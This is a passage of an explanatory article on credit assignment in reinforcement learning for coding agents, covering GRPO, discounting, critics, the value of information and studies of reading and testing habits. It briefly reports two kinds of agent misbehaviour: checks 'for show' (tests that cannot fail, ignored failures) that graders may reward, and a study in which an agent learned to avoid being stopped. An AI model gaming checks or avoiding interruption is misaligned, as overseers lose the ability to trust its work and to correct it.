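# Credit assignment for delayed-payoff agent behaviours: reading first, testing and checking assumptions

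## How agents are trained by trial and reward

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands and open files as well as write text, and then act on the results. Much of the skill in this work lies in steps that do not directly advance the task. A competent programmer reads the surrounding code before making a change, and checks that a function returns what its name suggests. Such a step takes time immediately but helps only later, by leading to a better edit, and sometimes it does not help at all.

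Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The single score at the end is the feedback on everything the agent did. The credit assignment problem is to work out which earlier actions helped or hurt a later result, and it is hardest for actions whose benefit arrives late.

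### One episode of a coding agent

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) worked with a fairly typical coding agent in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's prompt contains a bug report from GitHub, and the agent works in a sandboxed copy of the software. It writes a command, such as a shell command that lists or searches files, or an edit that replaces a range of lines. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, which researchers call an observation. The agent then chooses its next command based on the whole history so far. Reading is useful because the rest of the environment stays hidden until the agent's commands reveal it.

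The loop runs until the agent issues a "submit" command or uses up its allowed number of turns. The training system then runs the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) through a suite of validation tests that the agent normally does not see. The reward is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it does not.

One complete attempt, from the first action to the final score, is an episode, which many papers call a "rollout" or "trajectory". The return is the sum of all rewards in the episode. In this setup every step before the last earns zero, so the return equals the final score. An outcome reward scores only the end result, while a process reward scores an intermediate step, such as one line of a mathematical derivation. Outcome rewards need not be pass-or-fail. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a commercial coding agent, describes a reward for correctness, succinctness and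 good engineering practice, with extra penalties for lapses such as writing a to-do list and then abandoning it.

These episodes are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, cites a setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per episode on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. With a pass-or-fail reward, each episode yields a single bit of feedback.

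### Imitation and reinforcement

Developers can also train an agent by showing it good examples. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, they take recorded transcripts and raise the probability that the model assigns to each token, given everything before it. The signal is dense because every token has a target. However, the model can learn only from what the transcripts show, so it can't pick up the habit of writing tests from transcripts in which nobody writes one.

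In reinforcement learning, the agent produces its own attempts, and their scores determine which become more likely. This requires no demonstrations, but the agent must happen to produce a good attempt before training can strengthen it.

Developers often combine imitation and reinforcement learning. Golubev and colleagues started with a model that solved about 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of SWE-bench. Much of its trouble came from malformed commands. They ran it ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 attempts whose patches passed the tests, and trained the model to imitate those, leaving out the turns with formatting errors. This raised its score to about 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. Because the imitation phase selected attempts only by whether their patches passed, it treated an attempt that guessed its way to a passing patch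 the same as one that had read the code first.

### The policy gradient

The basic update in this kind of reinforcement learning is the policy gradient. In the form most useful for agents it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;A_t\right]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, with weights $\theta$; $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $h_t$ is the history before it, and $J(\theta)$ is the expected return. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make this action more probable in this situation. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far to move them, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Training therefore runs some episodes, then makes the actions that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely.

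The result then depends on how $A_t$ is calculated. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the simplest method, REINFORCE, sets $A_t$ to the episode's return. This is right on average but very noisy, since the same action may precede success in one episode and failure in another. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the return the agent would have received anyway, reduces the noise.

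Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, gets its baseline by brute repetition. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the rest:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If three out of ten attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.53 and each failure about −0.65.

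Cursor's variant does not divide by the standard deviation, because when all attempts in a group are equally correct, the division magnifies trivial differences in behaviour. It also drops the original formula's averaging over the tokens of each attempt, which would give each token of a long attempt less weight than each token of a short one.

### What follows from comparing whole attempts

GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. Opening a file at turn 2, guessing wrong at turn 20 and repairing the mistake at turn 50 all receive the same credit or blame. Zhang points out that one wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

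Such training can reinforce careful habits, but only statistically. If five of the ten attempts in the earlier group began by reading the code, and two of those passed while only one of the other five did, the advantages of the reading attempts add up to about +1.09 and those of the rest to −1.09, so the update makes reading first more likely. If instead one reading attempt and two of the others passed, the signs reverse and the update discourages reading first. Over enough groups, a real benefit will outweigh this kind of luck, but a small benefit needs a great many groups.

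If all ten attempts in a group fail, or all ten succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent groups". They are common on hard tasks. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and one that solves it 2% of the time will do so about 82% of the time.

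*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of partial progress going unrewarded. A user wants a wake-up alarm moved and two other alarms switched off. One attempt reads the list of alarms and declares the task finished. Another moves the alarm and switches off one of the other two. Both score zero, and if no other attempt in the group succeeds, neither changes the model.

One remedy is to keep sampling. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used refinement of GRPO, discards groups in which all attempts got the same result and samples more until the batch is full. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that, with a success rate of $p$, collecting at least one success and one failure takes $1/(p(1-p))-1$ attempts on average. That is about 10 attempts at a 10% success rate and, by the same formula, about 100 at 1%. If each of an agent's attempts runs to a hundred thousand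 tokens, 100 attempts use about 10 million tokens.

### Discounting

A natural suspicion is that agents skip careful steps because their training values the future less than the present. Reinforcement learning has a standard device that does exactly this. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how many steps away it lies:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}R_{t+k+1}$$

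Discounting compounds quickly. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value with $\gamma=0.99$ per step, but only about 0.6% with $\gamma=0.95$. The total discount also depends on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, then even with $\gamma=0.9999$, a reward at the end of a 131,000-token episode keeps only about two millionths of its value when discounted back to the start.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when tasks never end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Episodes of language-model agents do end, and Yang and colleagues report that work on language models therefore commonly sets $\gamma$ to 1, which means no discount. *EPO* (2025) does so explicitly for agents in simulated household and science tasks. Plain GRPO has no place for a discount, because it gives each token the same value instead of a discounted one, as another textbook,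 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes. The discount factor is therefore seldom the reason an agent trained this way is short-sighted.

Some methods do discount rewards. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts turn by turn, and Ma and colleagues point out that GiGPO, which compares steps as well as whole attempts, uses a discount factor of 0.95 by default. They also tested the effect of such a discount by training three sizes of model with their own step-level method on AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday apps. Removing the 0.95 discount raised the share of completed tasks by roughly 3, 10 and 13 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. The smallest gain is weaker evidence than the other two because it is barely larger than the spread between training runs. The discounted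 models also finished in fewer turns, and lost most of their accuracy on medium and hard tasks. This happens because, among successful attempts, a discount gives the most credit to the shortest.

Sometimes the shortest attempt is the best one. In one game from *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments, a model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "higher" or "lower". Looking around before guessing has no benefit in this game, and stronger discounting pushed the model towards binary search, the optimal strategy.

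Developers can also penalize length without a discount. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that starts at a set number of turns and rises linearly to 1 at the turn limit. An agent that passes every test on its last permitted turn therefore receives a total reward of zero, the same as one that gives up early and fails. Cursor uses a gentler curve, in which each extra bit of effort adds less to the penalty as the episode goes on, so the pressure to finish quickly falls mainly on easy tasks. For an agent trained without a discount, explicit penalties like these are a more likely cause of haste than $\gamma$.

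### Critics, and the credit assignment problem

The older alternative to group comparison is a learned value function, or critic, a second model that estimates the expected return from the history so far. Its estimates can give each step a separate advantage. If the critic estimates a 0.3 chance of success, and the estimate rises to 0.5 after the agent opens the right file, that step's advantage is +0.2, whatever happens later. This makes a critic attractive for assigning credit to reading and checking, provided its estimates are accurate.

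In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the best-known method with a critic, the critic is a second network that is typically about as large as the agent itself. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic: the resources this extra network requires, and the difficulty of training it to be accurate at every token when the reward usually arrives only at the last one. Yang and colleagues report that critic-free methods now dominate the training of language models, though they note that some researchers see benefits from critics on long tasks.

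Marvin Minsky named the underlying problem in 1961, when he asked how to divide the credit for a won game of chess among the many decisions that went into it. He observed that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only where the decisions are largely independent. When an agent opens a file and then makes an edit based on its contents, the second decision depends heavily on the first, but GRPO gives both the same credit. Methods that try to do better by scoring individual steps need their own section.

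### Task horizon, turn limit and context length

People call an agent's work "long" in several senses, and the confusion does real damage when they compare experiments. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions that the task requires. It belongs to the task, whoever attempts it. The turn limit is a setting of the training system: the largest number of steps that it allows in an episode. Context length belongs to the model, and is the number of tokens that it can take into account at once. (The "time horizon" in news about AI progress is something else again, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate.)

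A task's horizon, the turn limit and the amount of context used can vary independently. A one-line fix still has a short horizon under a limit of 200 turns, while a task that needs 80 steps is impossible under a limit of 40. A single command that prints an enormous log can fill the context in one turn. A long task can also fit within a limited context, because Cursor trains its agent to summarise its work and continue from the summaries. The final reward goes to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so if a summary loses a vital fact and the task fails, that summary's tokens also receive the low reward.

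Experiments often change more than one training setting at a time. In the second stage of their reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues doubled the turn limit, raised the context length from 65,000 to 131,000 tokens and removed the easier tasks from the training set. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%, but that result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra turns.

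## Reading first, testing and checking assumptions: what they have in common

Reading a file, running a test and querying a database to confirm a guess all give the agent a fact that may improve a later decision. Decision theory has a measure of this benefit that gives delayed-payoff behaviour an exact definition.

### The value of information

In 1966 Ronald Howard, a professor at Stanford, worked out what it is worth to learn a fact before making a decision. *The Value of Information in War* illustrates his idea with an umbrella. On a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, going out without one in a $500 suit means an expected loss of $50. If an umbrella costs $20, it makes sense to buy one when there is no forecast. With a perfect forecast, a person would buy one only on the one day in ten when it will rain, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18. If umbrellas were free,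 people would take one whatever the forecast, and the forecast would be worth nothing.

In general, the value of making an observation $o$ before choosing an action $a$ is

$$\mathrm{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\right]-\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)]-c$$

This is the expected result of looking and then choosing the best action, minus the expected result of choosing now, minus a penalty $c$ for looking. For a coding agent, $U$ is the chance of completing the task, and $c$ covers the turns and tokens that looking uses, plus any penalty on length.

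A delayed-payoff behaviour is an action that does not itself advance the task and is worth taking only because it improves later decisions. Orientation helps the agent choose an edit, and verification helps it decide whether to submit the work or revise it.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent must total a shop's sales by day and assumes that the stored dates are in UTC. This assumption is wrong 20% of the time. The agent completes the task with probability 0.9 if it knows the true time zone or if its assumption happens to be right, and with probability 0.1 if its assumption is wrong and it doesn't know.

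Without a check, the agent's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With a reliable check, it is 0.9. The gain of 0.16 is the chance of an error (0.2) times the improvement from knowing about it (0.8). If the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 0.01 in the chance of success, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 1.25%.

Yet in 80% of runs the check only confirms what the agent had assumed, and the agent writes the same code it would have written without the check, a little later. The whole benefit comes from the other 20%, where the chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who watched only a few runs could easily conclude that the check was a waste of time.

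The example assumes a check that is always right, but tests written by language models are often wrong. *REAgent* (2026), which describes a system that uses generated tests to fix GitHub issues, counted a set of tests as correct if it reproduced the original bug, passed with the reference fix, and raised no false alarms about existing behaviour. Only 13% of the tests that models wrote without extra guidance met this standard. The system's method raised the share to between 23% and 46%.

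Suppose the date check catches 70% of wrong assumptions but also flags 20% of correct ones. An agent that acts on every alarm gains 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.112 from the errors it catches and loses 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 by changing dates that were right, so it would do slightly better without the check. Even after an alarm, the assumption is right 53% of the time, so an agent that weighed the evidence would look for more before changing anything. Much of the benefit of testing therefore depends on how the agent interprets a failed test. *REAgent* nevertheless reports that imperfect tests can improve results substantially.

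### Reasoning, exploration and checks for show

Reasoning for longer doesn't give an agent new information. If nothing in its context reveals the time zone, it can't work it out by thinking, but it can find out with a single query. Longer reasoning can lead to such a check, because the agent may notice that it is guessing. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared the same models at different reasoning-effort settings. Claude Opus 4.8 took 31 actions per task at the low setting and 54 at the highest, and about 13 of the 23 extra actions were searching and reading. The share of runs in which it tried to review its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%.

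In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying uncertain actions so that training can use the results. The benefit comes in future episodes, through changed weights, whereas reading a file helps within the same episode, through the context, and works just as well in an agent whose training has ended. The two are easy to confuse because studies of coding agents often use "exploration" to mean searching and reading a repository.

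A check is for show if its result could not change what the agent does next. An agent may write a test that cannot fail, or run the test suite and ignore the failures. Both look like careful work in a log, and a grader that rewards visible testing may encourage both.

A check made in good faith can be just as uninformative. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents repair software that they can also operate through its screen. In one run, GPT-6 Astra copied parts of a schedule incorrectly and then wrote tests that contained the same mistakes, so the tests could not expose them.

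### Hard cases

The value of a check depends on what the agent could expect beforehand, so a file that proves irrelevant may still have been worth opening. If any of five files could contain the faulty function, it is sensible to open them in turn, even though four don't contain it. An agent that opens a file for no reason and finds the bug was lucky, and that luck does not make random reading a good habit.

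The same applies to a test that passes first time. The agent submits the same patch it would have submitted without testing, but the test was still valuable because it could have failed. Running it again on unchanged code is worth almost nothing, unless its results vary from run to run.

A test that mainly benefits a later maintainer may improve a decision made a year later, by stopping someone from breaking the same function. That decision lies outside the episode, so the episode's return doesn't include the benefit. Credit assignment can only divide a reward that has arrived, so a developer who wants agents to write such tests must include their value in the score.

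Deciding when to stop is also hard. In principle, an agent should stop reading when the expected gain from the next file no longer justifies the effort of reading it, but it has to estimate both. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) isolated this decision by recording 408 runs in which an agent could read a repository but not change it. Its only task was to understand the software, and it had to judge when it understood enough.

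### What successful agents do

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared the habits of 19 agents with their resolution rates, the shares of tasks they solved. They analysed 9,374 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using automatic rules to label every step as reading, editing, testing or something else. Each agent combined a language model with a framework, the software that supplies its tools and instructions.

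Agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of +0.68. One agent running Claude Opus 4.5 waited until step 9.4 on average, while the agent running the much older and weaker Claude 3 Opus began with an edit. Agents that spent a larger share of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.78. These two correlations describe nearly the same behaviour, so they are roughly one piece of evidence. Validation effort, the share of all steps spent on tests and similar checks, had a weaker correlation with tasks solved, at +0.50.

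Two 32-step runs on the same bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, illustrate the pattern. An agent running Kimi K2 began by browsing the code, tried several patches that failed, and finally got a test to pass. An agent running GPT-4 edited the code on its first step, then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the end.

### Longer runs and harder tasks

Reading and testing make a run longer, but failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, found this pattern in the three agents they studied. Mehtiyev and Assunção found it in all 19 of theirs, with each agent's failed runs 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones.

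Task difficulty alone could produce this pattern. An agent might take 20 steps on every easy task and solve 90% of them, but take 60 steps on every hard task and solve 20%. Over 100 tasks of each kind, its successes would average about 27 steps and its failures about 56. The extra steps do no harm in this example, because the agent fails more often on tasks that need more steps.

To control for difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The link between longer runs and failure reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. This comparison does not control for agent ability, and stronger agents may take more steps for other reasons. Still, it removes the simplest argument for treating longer runs as a sign of trouble.

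However, more reading is not always better. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe an agent called Prometheus that fixed a bug in Django, a web framework, with a small change that followed the project's existing patterns. Two other agents built more complicated solutions to the same bug, and both failed. On a bug in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, Prometheus kept gathering context about configuration options until it reached a limit, and it never wrote a patch.

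In other cases the agent finds the relevant code and still fails. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that even in failed runs, agents identified the right files 72–81% of the time. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that no agent solved, although each needed at most ten changes in a single file. The best agent found the right file every time, but in ten of the tasks it misjudged where in the program's design the fix belonged or how far it should reach. One bug in the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it. The agent edited four display files to prevent the doubling, whereas the three-line reference fix restored the original value before saving.

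Across the 12 tasks, the agents' patches passed the agents' own tests. The value of a check is the chance of an error times the improvement from finding it. That improvement is small when the agent doesn't know what to do with the information, or when its tests are based on its own misunderstanding.

### Habits that do not adapt

If agents weighed the value of information, they would read more when unsure and less when the task was clear. Mehtiyev and Assunção looked for this adjustment in six agents and found almost none. The agent running Claude 3 Opus started with an edit whether the task required a small patch or a large one, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 made its first edit at about step 9.5 in both cases. The strong agents spent 35–37% of their steps on validation at every patch size, and the weak ones spent 12–19%.

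They conclude that agents apply fixed strategies. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because patch size is a poor measure of uncertainty. An agent cannot know the size of the correct patch before it finds the bug, and the 12 unsolved tasks show that a tiny patch can require a difficult decision. A fairer test would check whether agents read more when the bug report is vague or the code is unfamiliar.

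The Trae framework with the model Doubao-Seed-Code solved 78% of the tasks while using 0.1% of its steps for validation. The date example suggests a possible reason. If a stronger model's assumptions were wrong 2% of the time instead of 20%, the same check would be worth 0.016 instead of 0.16, and a modest penalty for running it could outweigh that benefit. Testing can therefore be nearly worthless for an agent that seldom makes the mistakes its tests would catch, even if it is valuable for most agents.

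### Looking before and after an edit

Wang and colleagues examined the same habits on different work, the 105 tasks in CUA-SWE, which cover web development, games, mobile apps and DevOps (running software services). They annotated a sample of 214 runs in detail. In 116 of these, the agent could use the application's screen and made a substantive edit. The agent observed the relevant behaviour of the software before its first edit in 83 of those 116 runs and did not in 32, and the order was unclear in one. They also recorded whether the agent went back to the screen to check its last edit.

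| Kind of task | Observed behaviour before first edit | Success when agent checked last edit | Success when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 19 of 32 runs | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| Games | 14 of 31 runs | 16.6% | 12.8% |
| DevOps | 32 of 32 runs | 68.1% | 5.9% |
| Mobile | 18 of 21 runs | 83.7% | 10.6% |

The success rates are weighted to represent all the runs the sample was drawn from. The gaps are large everywhere except in games, where the annotators could not tell whether there was a final check in 13 of the 31 runs. The groups are small (only 10 mobile runs had a final check and 11 did not), and Wang and colleagues call the figures descriptive associations. Causation may also run partly the other way, because an agent that exhausts its budget in the middle of a repair will fail without having had a chance to check its last edit.

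One task shows how such a check can help. GPT-6 Astra fixed a fault in resizing objects in a graphical editor, then dragged an object beyond its frame and found that the editor lost the selection. It made another edit, repeated the drag and submitted a patch that passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also fixed the resizing but left the selection fault in place, and both failed the task.

### Why correlations cannot settle the question

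The ability of the underlying model could also explain the correlations across the 19 agents. A stronger model may read before editing, test more and write better patches, and the better patches alone could account for its success. If so, teaching a weak model to wait nine steps before its first edit would achieve little.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the model mattered more than the framework. Changing the model within one framework, SWE-agent, moved the resolution rate by as much as 51.5 percentage points, while changing the framework around Claude Sonnet 4 moved it by 3.8. The 19 agents are also not fully independent, because twelve use one of two frameworks and several share a model. Their models range from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so any habit that became more common between those releases would correlate with success, whether or not it helped.

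The first edit is also hard to detect, because agents often change files through short Python programs typed directly into the command line, which a parser can fail to recognize as edits. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) identified ten such commands, each in a different repository, that changed source code without changing the recorded phase of the run. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.6 Sol made 72% of its recognized edits through Python scripts. A parser that misses such edits will record the first edit too late, and if strong models use this method most, the error will exaggerate the link between patience and success.

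Agents can reach nearly the same success rate with quite different habits. Badertdinov and Golubev analysed 143,209 runs and picked out 60 pairs of agents that used the same framework and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. All 60 pairs differed on at least two of six measures of how they worked, such as the share of actions spent on reading and searching, or the number of test runs. Such differences appeared only 6.4% of the time when the researchers compared each agent with itself across separate runs. The habits may still be useful, because a weaker model that checks its work may match a stronger one that doesn't.

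*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models in one simple framework on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%. The rate of test-writing differed much less between a model's solved and unsolved tasks than between models. Across the six models, agents that had written tests ran them about 6.5 times on tasks they failed and 4.8 times on tasks they solved, presumably because hard tasks prompt more testing. The test files contained more statements that print values than assertions, which fail if a condition does not hold, so many of the tests were partly a way of seeing what the program does.

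### Experiments that change the behaviour

A better test holds the model fixed and changes the habit. Chen and colleagues did this for test-writing by rerunning four models on all 500 tasks with prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. They compared each run with the same model's original attempt. Depending on the model, the agents started or stopped writing test files as requested on 37% to 93% of the tasks. The number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For three of the models, the number of model calls or tokens used changed substantially.

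This is direct evidence against a large benefit from writing new test files on tasks of this kind, but it does not rule out a moderate one. If a prompt changes behaviour on only 37% of tasks, a difference of 13 solved tasks in 500 would correspond to about 7 percentage points on the tasks where behaviour changed. The experiment also varied only one form of verification, since an agent that writes no new test file can still run the project's existing tests or print a value from the command line.

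In the CUA-SWE benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks with and without access to the application's screen. On tasks whose instructions and code already specified the required behaviour, access made little or no difference on average across eight models. Success was 23.9% in both conditions on web tasks, and 10.0% with the screen and 10.6% without it on games. On tasks that required further material, such as a drawing displayed in the application, access raised success from 8.9% to 50.9% on the web and from 0.6% to 48.8% in DevOps.

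The value of information predicts this contrast, since an observation is worth most when it supplies something the agent lacks and needs. However, the researchers built the second group of tasks around material that was not in the code, so the size of the gain reflects their design. The experiment also removed a source of information for the whole run, which is a much stronger change than discouraging an agent from looking before it edits.

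An agent can also receive a warning just before it acts. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trained a small model to watch a coding agent and allow each proposed action, redirect the agent with advice, or pause it. With Qwen3-Coder as the agent, this raised the share of solved tasks from 30% to 44% on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified. A well-timed interruption can therefore prevent failures, but the advice itself may have helped as much as any extra reading or testing it prompted.

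None of these experiments isolates the effect of reading before editing. To do that, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks with the same tools and, in some runs but not others, block edits until the agent had read a set amount of code. Until they do, the strongest evidence for reading first is a correlation that model quality could largely explain.

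## Why short training episodes under-reward these behaviours

Even if reading before editing makes an agent more successful, reinforcement learning on short episodes may fail to teach it. A simple argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reading and checking cost the agent turns and tokens within the episode.
2. Much of their benefit comes later.
3. Training reinforces only what raises the score within the episode.
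4. Short episodes therefore reinforce reading and checking weakly, or even discourage them.

Each premise is only partly true, so the conclusion holds for some ways of training and fails for others.

### How far the premises hold

Reading takes effort but does not always reduce the reward. With a pass-or-fail score, no discount and a generous turn limit, an attempt that passes after 50 turns gets the same reward as one that passes after 20. Reading lowers the reward only if there is a discount or length penalty, or if the agent runs out of turns.

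Training limits can leave agents less room for careful work than they have in evaluation. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes coding agents that train with at most 60 turns and about 65,000 tokens per attempt, because GRPO needs several attempts at every task and long attempts use a lot of compute. In evaluation, when they are no longer learning, the agents get 150 turns and twice the context, which leaves them "room to read, verify, and submit".

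The premise that the benefits come later is ambiguous, because they can come later in the same episode or after it ends. Opening a file at turn 2 usually helps the agent make an edit later in the same attempt, say at turn 20. The final score then includes the benefit, and the 18-turn delay does not reduce the credit, because GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. But when a test mainly helps a later maintainer, most of its benefit comes after the episode ends, so the final score does not include it.

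On average, outcome rewards reinforce only what raises the score within the episode. But an agent uses the same weights on every task, so a habit that raises the score on some tasks may carry over to tasks where it doesn't, or to longer ones. *e3* (2025) trained a small language model to verify and refine its answers to mathematics problems, and the model's accuracy kept improving as its token budget grew to twice the one used in training.

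Some measurements contradict the conclusion. *CodeMidas* (2026), which builds training tasks out of existing code, compared coding agents before and after reinforcement learning. On all three of its benchmarks, the trained agents read and searched more before their first edit. They also ran more distinct checks after their last edit, an average of 2.53 compared with 2.03 before training, although this change varied between benchmarks. Runs grew from 37 to 50 turns on bug-fixing tasks and shrank from 155 to 123 on tasks that required a whole program. Golubev and colleagues' agent also took more steps per attempt after they doubled its turn limit and removed the easier tasks.

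Training on final scores can therefore produce more careful agents. When it doesn't, people often blame a "weak signal", but that phrase covers four separate problems:

- The benefit arrives after the episode has ended.
- The task is too small for mistakes to compound.
- A penalty or a tight limit charges the agent for reading and checking.
- The agent's later steps cannot yet use what it has found out.

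The right fix depends on which problem a developer has. Raising the turn limit won't help if the task is too small, and making the task bigger won't help much if the agent ignores what it reads.

### Benefits that arrive after the episode

Researchers met this problem with simulated robots long before they trained language-model agents. Training usually resets a robot after a fixed number of steps so that it experiences many different situations. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) pointed out that such a limit may be part of the task, as in a race against the clock, or a training convenience that will not exist when the robot is in use.

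One of their examples is a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. The agent loses one point for each move and none for standing still, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that knows how much time remains learns to stand still whenever both goals are out of reach. This is the right choice if the world really ends after three steps. Otherwise, the agent gives up 50 points to avoid losing a few, because moving is penalised during the episode but the reward would come after it ends.

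Their remedy is bootstrapping, which means using an estimate of future reward in place of rewards that the agent has not yet observed. At each step, the critic learns to predict a target $y$:

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the next state and $\hat v(s')$ is the critic's estimate of future rewards. The common mistake is to use the first line when a time limit ends the episode, which trains the critic to predict no reward afterwards.

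With the correct target, an agent can learn long plans from short episodes. Episodes that start beside the 50-point goal teach the critic that nearby squares are valuable. An episode that starts further away and stops on one of those squares then gets credit for arriving there. The value spreads outwards in this way until the agent walks to the 50-point goal from anywhere on the grid.

The same change made a large difference to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When the time limit counted as part of the task and the robot was given the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment. With bootstrapping, it trained on episodes of a few hundred steps and learned to hop for at least a million. Agents can therefore learn long-term behaviour from short episodes, provided that the critic's estimates are good.

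Later work supports the distinction. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for simulated robots that reached the limit often, and noted that researchers often overlook or fail to document whether they do this. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop an agent in the middle of an episode. When the researchers treated this as a real ending, the agent learned to avoid being stopped even with the reward for doing so set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. An ending cuts off all later rewards, so it heavily penalizes whatever led to it. The researchers instead treated the stop as an interruption and had the critic estimate the rewards that would have followed.

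*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead keeps the episode running past its nominal end until discounting makes the missing rewards negligible. If rewards are at most 1 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, its formula requires about 460 extra steps to keep the missing discounted reward below 1. The required extension grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the method does not suit language-model agents that train without a discount.

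Bootstrapping is also hard to transfer to these agents. GRPO has no critic, so it has no value estimate to use at the limit. A method with a critic could bootstrap, but the critic would have to estimate, from a half-finished repair, the chance that the finished patch will pass. Pardo and colleagues warn that their method depends on reliable predictions, and recommend starting episodes from varied situations so that the agent sees enough of what lies beyond the limit.

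Language model developers have found other ways to handle unfinished attempts. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the system used to train the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 stores an unfinished attempt and resumes it in a later training step, so the attempt can reach its real ending and receive its real score. A method called ESPO instead stops an unpromising attempt early and scores it as a failure. That could be harmful for a coding agent, because an attempt that has so far only read files may look unpromising. The survey finds no established evidence that early stopping transfers to agent tasks whose reward is decided late.

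If a hard limit makes every attempt in a group run out of tokens before giving an answer, the group also provides no learning signal. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), which studies mathematics problems, calls this reward starvation. Some developers discard attempts that exceed the limit, but Golubev and colleagues advise caution. Their overlong attempts often came from an agent stuck in a loop, and an agent that is never penalised for such attempts does not learn to break out of the loop.

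All of these methods deal with attempts that the training system interrupts. But when a coding agent submits its patch, the episode has really ended, so a critic would be right to expect no more reward. Benefits to later maintainers can affect the score only if the training task includes later work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) offers a possible basis for such tasks, a benchmark where agents keep building on their own code through successive features, upgrades and migrations. Most of its graders retest earlier behaviour at each step, so a test the agent writes in the first step could prevent a failure in the fourth. To reward the agent for writing that test, developers would have to train on the whole sequence and pass the later scores back to the earlier steps.

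### Tasks too small for mistakes to compound

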